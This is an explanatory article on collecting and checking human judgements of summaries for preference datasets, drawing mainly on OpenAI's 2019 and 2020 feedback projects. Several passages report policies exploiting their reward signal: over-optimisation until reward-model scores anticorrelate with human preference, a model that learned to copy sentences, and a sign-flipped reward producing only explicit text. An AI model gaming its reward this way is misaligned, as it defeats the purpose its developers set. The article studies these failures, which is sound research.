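# Human evaluation of summaries: collecting, checking and reporting the judgements in preference datasets

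## What summary judgements are and how they are used

A summary judgement is a person's assessment of how well a short text represents a longer one. In a comparison, the person reads two or more summaries of the same text and picks the best. In a rating, the person scores one summary on a fixed scale, either overall or for a single quality such as accuracy. Some projects also ask the person to edit a summary to improve it or remove an error. The researchers who design the task and will use the answers usually hire other people, called labellers, to do most of the judging. A collection of comparisons, or of ratings turned into comparisons, is called a preference dataset. AI developers use these datasets to train and test language models.

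Much of what is publicly known about how to run this work comes from two OpenAI projects. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained a language model on labellers' choices between summaries, but the resulting model mostly copied sentences from the source. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) used similar source texts, larger models and much closer contact with labellers. Their labellers preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones.

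### Why people do the judging

Most texts have several good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues print a post by a 20-year-old man who wants tips for a first date at the beach the next day. A reader could defend either his own summary or the trained model's. His mentions a three-year relationship and his terror, but not that the couple will cycle to the beach. The model's includes the cycling and the request for tips, but leaves out the relationship.

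This is a problem for any automatic score that compares a summary with a model answer. The most common is ROUGE, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with a reference summary, the human-written summary that comes with the source text in a dataset. Suppose the reference reads "The council rejected the plan to close the library." A summary that changes only "rejected" to "approved" reverses the meaning but still shares eight of the nine words. A correct summary, such as "The library stays open after councillors voted the proposal down", may share only three.

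In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same document. The average scores in three datasets were between 25 and 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If human summaries are the standard of quality, they ought to score far higher. The choice of reference also changed which systems ranked highest, and most summarisation datasets have only one reference per text. ROUGE nonetheless appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers the team surveyed.

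ROUGE often tracks human judgement poorly. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic scores, lists many studies with missing or inconsistent correlations. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the labeller preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score when both summaries came from the same model. This happened about 57% of the time for models that had only learned to imitate reference summaries, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the model trained on human judgements. People found the second set of pairs harder too, but labellers still agreed with each other on about 60% of them. Casola and colleagues found weak or no correlation between ROUGE and human ratings, with lower correlations for summaries by large language models than for those by older systems.

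### The two source collections

Both OpenAI projects took their texts from the same two sources. The first is Reddit, a discussion site where writers of long posts often add a line headed "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, realised that these lines were free summaries and gathered them automatically. The collection holds about 4 million pairs of post and summary from 2006 to 2016, according to Webis (2017), the group that publishes it. Stiennon's team started from a version with about 3 million posts and cut it to 123,169. They removed duplicates and kept only forums that a general reader could follow. They also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would affect the judgements less. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships.

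Some users write a TL;DR line to ask a question or give a verdict rather than a summary, according to the collection's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

The second collection, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs news articles with the bullet-point "highlights" that the two outlets published alongside them. News stories tend to put the main facts first, so a simple baseline called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, does well. It produces an extractive summary, meaning one made of sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summary is written in new words. Copied sentences are usually accurate, but a model can combine facts wrongly when it writes new ones.

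In the 2020 project, labellers gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the highlights 5.54. Lead-3 was one and a half times as long, which raised its score, but it still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length. The researchers suspected a labelling mistake and checked 143 of the judgements. In 20 of them, the labeller had rated lead-3 higher by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 highlights omitted a key point, often because their writers assumed that the reader had seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. Ten contained information that was not in the article. Beating the reference summary, in either collection, therefore does not necessarily show that a system writes good summaries.

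### From a comparison to a trained model

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that designers train models on human judgements because they can seldom write down a formula for what they want, and because people find it easier to judge an output than to produce a good one. The 2020 project trained its model on judgements in three steps.

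The researchers first collected comparisons. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the reference and the current policy (the model that writes the summaries), and labellers judged which of two was better. The released dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

Next came the reward model, a second model that reads a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts it so that the summary the labeller preferred gets the higher number. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

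loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a labeller picks the first summary. Labellers in the 2019 project picked the best of four summaries, and the project used an extension of the same formula that compares the chosen summary with all the options at once.

Suppose summary A is better than summary B, and the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(2) = 0.88. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13 (using natural logarithms). If the labeller mistakenly picks B, the loss is −log 0.12 = 2.13. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly a label moves the scores, and it is 0.12 for the right label and 0.88 for the wrong one. One wrong label therefore moves the scores together about seven times as strongly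 as one right label moves them apart.

The lasting damage from a wrong label depends on whether other labels repeat the mistake. If many people judged this pair and a share p of them picked A, the loss would be smallest at a gap of log(p/(1 − p)). That gap is 2.2 when nine in ten labels are right and 0.85 when seven in ten are. Scattered mistakes shrink the gap but leave A ahead. If the labellers share a bias and most of them pick B, the gap turns negative, and collecting more labels reinforces the wrong order.

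In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. The quantity it maximises is

R = r − β log(π/π₀).

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to a summary, π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues let policies drift further, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. With moderate optimisation, a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate them.

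Developers can also skip the reward model and optimise the policy directly on the same comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this option has regained interest for language models. However, researchers can test a separate reward model by itself and use it to score unlabelled summaries.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on labels is to have two people judge the same items. The agreement rate, A, is the share of items on which they give the same answer. It means little without C, the rate that random answers would produce. Chance-corrected agreement is

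(A − C)/(1 − C),

the agreement above chance as a share of the most that is possible. It is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement.

Suppose two people agree on 60% of items. With two options, random answers would match half the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20. With four options, random answers would match a quarter of the time, so the corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47.

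In OpenAI's 2019 project, researchers picking the best of four Reddit summaries agreed with each other 61% of the time. In its 2020 project, researchers choosing between two agreed 73% of the time. Corrected for chance, the figures are 0.48 and 0.46, so the later task was apparently no easier to agree on, although the summaries differed and the 2020 figure leaves out comparisons where either person was indifferent.

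Cohen's kappa is the usual version of this statistic. It uses the same formula but calculates C from how often each person actually gives each answer. The difference matters when one answer is much more common than the others. If two labellers each call 80% of summaries "good" at random, they will still match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of summaries. LLaMA-3.2-3B reached 65.8% accuracy against expert human ratings, but its kappa was 0.03, which is close to guessing.

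### What the judgements are for

Besides supplying training data, summary judgements are used to evaluate finished systems directly, with people's verdicts as the result. A shrinking share of papers include such tests, but they remain the most direct evidence available. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had labellers rate and rank six summaries of each of 1,820 sources, one by a person and five by models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summary ranked above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but lower than the GPT and Claude models' summaries on coherence.

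Casola and colleagues got a different result a year earlier, when three master's students typically scored summaries by older models above human ones. Better models cannot explain the difference, since the newer ones did worse. It must come from the texts, the references or the labellers, so "people preferred X" is hard to interpret on its own.

The third use is checking AI judges, which are language models that score or compare summaries in place of people. They are cheap, but their verdicts need to be checked against human ones. Liu and colleagues found that five AI judges matched the human majority on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. Corrected for chance agreement between two options, that is roughly 0.43 to 0.68. A good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across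 Domains and Languages* (2025) found that the match varied with the quality being judged, the subject area and the language, and that no model was best in every case.

AI judges can also systematically favour human-written or machine-written summaries. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), they rarely chose the human-written summary, and most models favoured the machine-written one more strongly when the two shared few words. The judges in Liu's study instead ranked human summaries higher. Only human labels on the same texts can show whether a judge's preference is biased or justified.

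### Three meanings of data quality

Calling a preference dataset "high quality" can mean any of three things, and a dataset can have one without the others.

Consistency is how far labellers agree with each other. Fidelity is how far their answers match the standard the researchers had in mind. Labellers who all reward the same irrelevant feature are consistent but have low fidelity. In the 2019 project, on Reddit summaries with four options, labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time but with a researcher only 38% of the time, according to an appendix table in Ziegler and colleagues. (The main text gives 46% for agreement between labellers and researchers, which appears to be a slip.) That difference is within the margin of error. The contrast between the 38% and the 61% agreement among researchers is firmer. Fidelity was much higher in the 2020 project. On one subset with two options,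 labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

Labels are useful for training if adding them makes the resulting model better, which neither agreement figure measures. When Stiennon's team left out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model did not improve. Low-confidence labels helped the model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. Noisy labels may still help because even the weakest labellers matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. If their errors are unsystematic, training on the loss still moves the scores in the right direction on average.

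## How one project's labels came to reward copying

In the 2019 project, labellers almost always preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references, even though the model had mostly learned to copy sentences. Ziegler and colleagues did not consider this a success, and concluded that the labellers had applied a different standard from the one the researchers had in mind. Their paper gives enough detail to trace how that happened.

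### Collecting the labels

The researchers hired Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, to find and manage the labellers. They explained the task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. They told labellers that a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. For news articles, they also listed quotations that did not appear verbatim in the article as a fault.

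Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers. When several of them picked the same summary, the item could serve as a benchmark with a trusted answer. Scale mixed these benchmarks into the work of its freelance labellers, kept a running estimate of each person's reliability and dropped those who did badly. It only sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own. The freelancers therefore had to match the trusted labellers, who had learned the task from the short instructions and examples.

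The freelancers read each text and picked the best of four summaries, so that they could judge several summaries after reading the source once. An earlier version of the task used ratings from 1 to 10 instead. The researchers cut the sources to 500 tokens and the summaries to between 55 and 75 tokens.

Labels went into training as they arrived. The policy, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, generated two million summaries during training, and the system kept at least 1,000 requests open with Scale throughout. It trained the reward model once at the start and 19 more times along the way, and paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Of the labels due after the start, three quarters had to arrive by the halfway point of training. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a post accompanying the paper, reports that Scale typically returned a label about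 30 minutes after the policy generated the summaries.

### What the model learned

To compare two systems, the researchers took 1,024 texts from each collection, asked three labellers to judge each one and counted the majority verdict. The model trained on 60,000 labels beat the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. It also copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

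The model's summaries opened with the source's first three words for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles, but almost never when the source began with a greeting or a tag such as "Winner:". The original model also skipped these openings, so this behavior may not have come from the human labels.

The table compares the 60,000-label model with its rivals. The figures for new sentences come from OpenAI's post. To measure accuracy, the researchers themselves read summaries of 30 texts from each collection and counted the summaries that contained only statements the source supported.

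| Summaries | Sentences not in the source (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) | Wins against the 60,000-label model (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% / 92% | 6 / 6 | 4% / 9% |
| Model trained to imitate references | 97% / 84% | 8 / 19 | 3% / 20% |
| Imitation, then 60,000 labels | 94% / 70% | 11 / 20 | 20% / 26% |
| 60,000-label model | 29% / 2.5% | 26 / 29 | – |
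| Reference summaries | 99% / 97% | not counted | 4% / 16% |
| Lead-3 (first three sentences) | 0% / 0% | not counted | 55% / 60% |

Thirty texts is a small sample, but the differences in accuracy are large. A sentence usually stays true when a model copies it whole. The models that wrote new sentences often made them false by swapping names or running several sentences together. Labellers who preferred the copying model to the others were therefore mostly choosing the accurate summary, as instructed.

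The comparison with the references is harder to defend. The references contain almost no copied sentences, and the researchers considered them accurate and better than the model's summaries at conveying the overall message. They should have done well if labellers were rewarding accuracy and coverage, but they lost badly to the model and even more badly to lead-3, which beat them on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

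The win rates could not have revealed the problem, because the labellers who judged the finished model came from the same pool as those who had trained it. This kind of evaluation, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous", shows that the model has learned what labellers reward, but not that they reward the right thing. The researchers also looked at the outputs themselves throughout the project, but they were uneasy about publishing their own judgements, and the accuracy count is the only one of these in the paper.

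### What the agreement figures can show

After collection finished, two researchers labelled a sample of 100 items that five labellers had already labelled. They did this for Reddit summaries and for a second task, in which labellers picked the most positive of four continuations of a book passage. The figures in brackets are corrected for chance.

| Who agrees with whom | Reddit summaries | Positive continuations |
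|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 46% ± 2 (0.28) | 38% ± 2 (0.17) |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% ± 5 (0.17) | 44% ± 5 (0.25) |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 (0.48) | 62% ± 5 (0.49) |

On Reddit, labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own. This difference is weak evidence by itself because, if the margins are standard errors, the eight-point gap is only about one and a half times its own standard error. On the other task, labellers agreed more with the researchers than with each other, but that gap is also within the margin of error.

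However, careless labelling would not be expected to produce equal figures. Suppose each person gives the right answer with a fixed probability and otherwise guesses. The chance-corrected agreement between two people is then the product of their probabilities. Agreement of 0.48 between researchers implies a probability of about 0.69 for each. For a researcher and a labeller to agree at 0.17, the labeller's probability must be about 0.25. Two such labellers would agree with each other at only 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.06, but the observed figure is 0.28. For the positive continuations, the same calculation predicts 0.13, close to the observed 0.17.

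This model is crude because it treats every item as equally hard, and a mixture of easy and hard items would raise the agreement between labellers. Still, it makes a separate standard among the Reddit labellers seem more likely than it would from the error bars alone. The results for the other task look like ordinary noise.

Even if the labellers shared a standard, the table cannot show that the standard favoured copying, because all the summaries in the sample came from the original model, which rarely copied a whole sentence. The researchers did not measure agreement on the kind of summary that the trained model later produced.

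### Why copying won

The instructions partly explain why the labels rewarded copying. They penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so a copied sentence was a safe choice. The rule against altered quotations made it even safer for news. The original model sometimes copied, and the summaries it copied were usually accurate. Labellers chose those summaries, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy produced more of them. Ziegler and colleagues write that the result "degenerated to copying" but at least did not lie.

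This account explains why the model copied, but not why labellers preferred copied text to accurate references. OpenAI's post offers a second explanation for that preference. Labellers want to work quickly, and copying is very easy to check. Someone who follows the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" can finish an item without weighing what matters in the text. A new sentence takes more work to check, because the labeller has to find the relevant passages and decide whether they support it.

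The researchers inferred this shortcut from the results and do not report how long labellers took or what reasons they gave. The win rates are also consistent with a sincere view that a summary in the source's own words is more trustworthy. Better checks can catch labellers who take the shortcut, but those who sincerely hold this view need clearer instructions.

The quality checks were also unlikely to catch either group. Scale had drawn the benchmark items from the original model's summaries. At the start of training these looked just like the summaries being labelled, but the trained policy's summaries grew increasingly different. A freelancer could in principle have learned to recognise the benchmark items. More importantly, a freelancer who couldn't recognise them could still pass the checks and choose copied text everywhere else, because the benchmark items contained so little of it.

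The task itself added to the problem, because labellers often had to choose among four summaries with different faults, such as one that left out a key point and another that repeated itself. Honest people weigh such faults differently, so disagreement with a trusted answer was a poor sign of carelessness. The researchers suggested that asking labellers for a correction instead might produce clearer answers.

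### Live and batched collection

The researchers had a good reason to collect labels live. Once the policy changes, a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries has to score text unlike its training data. Fresh labels on the current policy's summaries keep the reward model up to date. For comparison, the researchers also trained a version using 60,000 labels for the original model's summaries alone. The live version beat it on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, and the researchers found that the version trained without live labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

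That advantage may be partly due to luck. In the same set of comparisons, the model trained on 30,000 live labels beat the one trained on 60,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, although more labels should have helped. Training runs vary, and the researchers could not afford to have people judge repeated runs. For the positive continuations, which needed only 5,000 labels, live collection made no difference.

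The drawbacks of live collection were clearer. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran at once, so a fault in any of them could break the whole system. Quality control suffered most, because by the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model had often already been trained on some of that person's answers. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a training run had ended, sometimes well after.

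One accident shows how little anyone could intervene during training. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward in the positive-continuation task, and the same error caused a second reversal that kept the text fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training was over. They later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the process.

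They preferred to work in batches instead. The researchers collect a large set of labels on the current policy's summaries, train the reward model on them, and hold it fixed while they train the policy. They then collect a new set on the new policy's summaries and retrain the reward model on all the labels so far. This leaves time between rounds to check the labels and remove bad ones before they affect training. The drawback is that the reward model goes out of date within a round.

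OpenAI's 2020 project collected its labels in batches. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models on a growing pool of about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and finally 65,000 comparisons. They admit that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from in each round. The results were much better than in 2019, but batching cannot explain all of the improvement, since the team also used larger models and trained its labellers far more closely. The 2019 test does not isolate the effect of haste either, because the researchers used Scale's process, which was built for fast turnaround, even for the labels they did not collect live.

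Working in rounds has since become common, although the judge is often no longer a person. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes methods that generate thousands of responses per round and have a reward model pick the better ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studies direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. It notes that fully live methods need frequent access to a human or automatic judge, which can raise costs significantly. In its own experiments, the model generates a batch of responses before training begins.

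### Whether the labellers were wrong

The labellers in the 2020 project had much more training and regular contact with the researchers, yet they too rated lead-3 above the reference summaries on news. As the previous section described, when the researchers rechecked a sample, they traced the strongest of these verdicts (20 of the 143 in the sample) mainly to references that left out key points or added information.

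Excluding these 20 cases would have raised the references by about 0.5 points relative to lead-3, closing most of the original 0.69-point gap. The sample had only seven strong verdicts in the other direction. The researchers read the labellers' explanations and found the labellers' judgements reasonable. This was a marked change from OpenAI's 2019 paper, which shared six authors with this one and had called the references accurate and better at conveying the message.

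The recheck was not an independent test, because the researchers looked only at strong verdicts for lead-3 and could see the labellers' reasons. But a reader can verify missing points and added facts against the article, so the finding does not depend much on taste.

The 2019 setup may have made the references look worse still. The researchers cut articles to 500 tokens, and many news articles are longer than that. A labeller who saw only the shortened text would have thought a highlight based on a later paragraph was made up, and labellers were instructed to mark down made-up content. The win rates against references on news are therefore poor evidence that the labellers were careless.

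Later work has confirmed that news references are often weak. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had labellers rate summaries of 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 100 from XSUM, whose references are the bold openings of BBC stories. The labellers judged 84% of the CNN/Daily Mail references faithful to the article, but only 37% of the XSUM ones. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 scored 99% and 97%. When the researchers gave that model five XSUM references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%.

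The team then paid freelance writers $4 an article for new summaries of about 50 words. On a scale of 1 to 5, these scored 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, while the original references scored 3.59 and 3.45. The references therefore scored low because of where they came from, and people can write much better summaries when asked. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post about the 2020 project, also acknowledges that the references in both of its collections are not of the highest possible quality.

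For *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) collected 50 recent news articles in the style of CNN/Daily Mail. Their annotators found unsupported or contradictory claims in 13 sentences of the reference summaries and in eight sentences of GPT-4's. Most of the errors in the references were additions, as in OpenAI's recheck. An addition may still be true, and whether it then counts as an error depends on the standard the researchers set. Liu and colleagues argue that human writers often add background knowledge on purpose, and that checking summaries only against the source penalises them for it. In their popular-science collection, the human summaries scored below the average of five models on such a check, but their scores recovered when the researchers compared the claims with outside sources.

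Some researchers now replace the references altogether. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses summaries by large language models instead, arguing that poor references make automatic scores agree less with human preferences. This makes the models' summaries the standard of quality, which is doubtful where human summaries are better, as they were in all five collections that Liu's team tested.

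Annotators who work carefully can also prefer copied text. Zhang's team asked people to compare the freelance writers' summaries with those of the GPT-3 model, which copied much longer stretches of the article. Overall, the annotators liked the two equally, but they differed so much individually that their agreement was barely above chance. One of them had also written summaries for the study, mostly in new words, yet preferred the model's 57% of the time. This is only one person's result and is close to an even split, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who votes for copied text is taking a shortcut.

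The case against the 2019 labels is stronger on Reddit. The 2019 labellers chose lead-3 over the reference on 97% of posts, but Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying methods did poorly with their own labellers. Their smaller reward model, trained on their own labellers' comparisons, scored the reference above lead-3 on 63% of posts, and their larger one did so on 56%. Both models tended to favour longer summaries, which should have helped lead-3.

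The two projects' data differed. Stiennon's team had removed references of fewer than 24 tokens and found that those under 16 were usually poor, while Ziegler's team describe no such filter. Very short references may account for some of the 97%, but probably not all of it. The labellers' standard is the most plausible explanation for the rest.

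## Deciding what counts as a good summary and writing the instructions

Before writing any instructions, a team has to choose whether labellers should apply the researchers' idea of a good summary or their own, because this determines who is right when a labeller and a researcher disagree. OpenAI's researchers implicitly favoured their own idea when they were disappointed that the 2019 labels departed from it. Other projects have deliberately let labellers apply theirs.

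### Whose standard the labels follow

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that labellers can have. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that both OpenAI projects used.)

In the extension model, labellers apply the researchers' judgement to cases that the researchers have no time to consider. A researcher who thinks a label is wrong can overrule it. In the evidence model, labellers help establish something that does not depend on the researchers, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. A surprising label then gives the researchers a reason to reconsider. In the authority model, labellers have a right to decide, usually because they represent the public, and their decision carries weight even if the researchers believe it is mistaken.

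Each role calls for different people, questions and checks. The questions in this table adapt Coyne's examples to summaries.

| Role of the labellers | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the researchers' judgement | People who judge as the researchers do | Which summary best fits our guidelines? | Agreement with researchers or among labellers |
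| Give evidence about a fact | People with the knowledge to judge it | Does the post support this statement? | Agreement among labellers |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Which summary would most users of this forum prefer? | Neither kind of agreement |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample | Which summary should the system write? | Neither kind of agreement |

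Agreement is a poor check in the last two rows because people who represent a varied population can be expected to disagree.

Coyne classes OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 projects as extension, along with InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained to follow users' instructions. The developers' own words support this. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. By contrast, researchers at Anthropic mostly let their labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne classes this approach as evidence.

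Stiennon's team considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but they did not recommend their approach for every task. Where people might disagree about how a model should behave, they wrote, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard. They added that members of the groups affected by the technology should help to define good behaviour and work as labellers.

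The researchers did not begin with a shared standard for summaries. They agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons in the main test, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. These discussions may therefore have produced part of the standard that labellers had to learn.

Coyne recommends treating labels differently depending on the quality being judged. Developers can reasonably decide matters of style for themselves, but they have no special insight into whether a statement is true. For summaries, this suggests treating labels on accuracy as evidence. Stiennon's team did this when they checked and accepted their labellers' surprising preference for lead-3 over the news references. Under a strict extension model, they could have overruled it. Coyne allows this kind of mixture when researchers want labels to track a fact.

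If the instructions leave the labellers' role unclear, Coyne expects some to guess what the company wants, some to follow their own views and others to imagine what the public thinks. Coyne's example is a line telling InstructGPT's labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The full instructions also defined each word and explained how to weigh them, so labellers had less to guess than they would have from that line alone. Coyne suggests that these different readings of the role partly explain low agreement between labellers, but does not test this, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect judgements.

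### Whether labellers have a settled preference

All three roles depend on the assumption that a label expresses a judgement the labeller actually holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever a question brings to mind.

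The team looked for signs of this in two datasets where the same person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In 44 of those pairs, the prompt and the reply were identical both times. The team judged that 25 of these 44 gave people nothing to have a preference about. For example, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 others, the person could have been weighing real considerations differently each time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

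In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

These inconsistencies affected the overall results. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of that 13-point gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would improve if it were trained only on the more consistent raters' judgements.

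Neither dataset is about summaries, and the argument probably applies to summaries only in part. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are plausibly sound when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands the qualities being judged the same way. A labeller can check a summary's statements against the source, so accuracy is seldom a matter of preference. The argument is stronger when a labeller must weigh a small error against a missing point, because few people have a settled view on that before being asked.

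In one part of the 2020 project, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, which shows that most of those labels were not arbitrary. The remaining disagreements could reflect firm differences of opinion, or choices that the same person would reverse a week later. Measuring agreement between people can't reveal which, but a team could find out by showing labellers some of the same pairs again after a few weeks, with the summaries in the opposite order.

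That test would still miss the problem of one person taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean supportive, because each can be perfectly consistent while judging something different. Clearer instructions are the natural remedy.

### The 2020 instructions for comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues did many comparisons themselves before they wrote instructions. They also hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements, and only then drafted a text for a larger group. The version for Reddit posts began with a description of the site and a table that translated its slang into ordinary English. It defined a good summary, roughly, as a shorter text that keeps the essence of the original, tries to achieve the same purpose and conveys the same information. It then listed six qualities:

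1. Essence: whether the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: whether it is easy to read and expresses ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: whether it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: whether it serves the same purpose as the post.
5. Concision: whether it is short and to the point.
6. Style: whether its style matches the post's.

Qualities higher on the list generally carried more weight, but there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one against another. Labellers would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback, which later became a large part of their training. The researchers also supplied a worked comparison and examples of naive interpretations, which are notes on what a summary seems to say, written before reading the source. Neither the published excerpt nor the 2019 instructions mentioned copying.

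An order of importance settles fewer cases than it might seem to. Suppose a labeller scores how far summary A is ahead of summary B on each quality, with d₁ for essence, d₂ for clarity and so on. The labeller multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results. The instructions imply only that the weights get smaller down the list. In that case, A is certain not to lose only if none of the running totals

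d₁, d₁ + d₂, d₁ + d₂ + d₃, …

is negative. If A leads by two points on essence, ties on clarity, trails by three on accuracy and ties on everything else, the running totals are 2, 2 and then −1, so the order does not decide the matter. A labeller with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the first three qualities would prefer A by 3 points. Another with weights of 1.2, 1.1 and 1 would prefer B by 0.6. Both would have followed the instructions.

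Labellers could also interpret the definitions differently. A summary always contains less information than the post, so a labeller who took the accuracy question literally might mark down a summary for leaving things out. The instructions for ratings used accuracy in the more usual sense of whether the statements in the summary match the post.

### The rating scales

Labellers in the 2020 project also rated some summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers first rated a small set themselves to find points of confusion, then wrote the instructions and had a few labellers try them out. The final version included Reddit summaries with the researchers' own scores and explanations, and a list of answers to questions that the first labellers had asked. It described three points on each scale:

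| Quality | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Nobody could understand it | Errors or confusing wording make it somewhat hard to follow | Completely clear |
| Accuracy | Entirely wrong or invented | At least one substantial statement is missing from the post or contradicts it | Nothing false or misleading |
| Coverage | Nothing relevant to the post | At least one important point is missing | Every important point is there |
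| Overall | Terrible | Acceptable, but with a lot of room for improvement | Excellent |

An extra rule capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 if it made any statement, however small, that the post did not support. A score of 6 was presumably for a summary that made no unsupported statement but was slightly misleading. The researchers expected confusion about this and explained in their list of answers when to give a 6. They gave no such explanation for 5 and 6 on the coverage scale, although it is hard to see what lies between missing an important point and missing none.

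The cap replaces part of a general impression with a yes-or-no check, which should make scores more consistent. However, it treats true and invented additions alike, so a news highlight that added information from outside the article could not score above 5 for accuracy, even if every word was true.

Whether that is fair depends on what the writer was asked to do. In four of their five collections, Liu and colleagues told models not to add outside information, but in the popular-science collection they invited them to explain technical terms. A labeller who applied the 2020 cap to that collection would penalise a model for following its prompt.

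The cap also did not apply to the overall score. Labellers could consider accuracy and anything else they thought important, but they were free to give a summary 4 for accuracy and 7 overall. As in the comparisons, they decided for themselves how to weigh one quality against another.

For news, the researchers asked labellers to put less emphasis on how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the reference summaries had originally been bullet points. They also asked for less emphasis on matching the article's intent, which matters more for a post that asks for advice. Both changes are reasonable, but they mean that the same coherence or overall score means something slightly different in the two collections.

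### The 2021 guidelines for books

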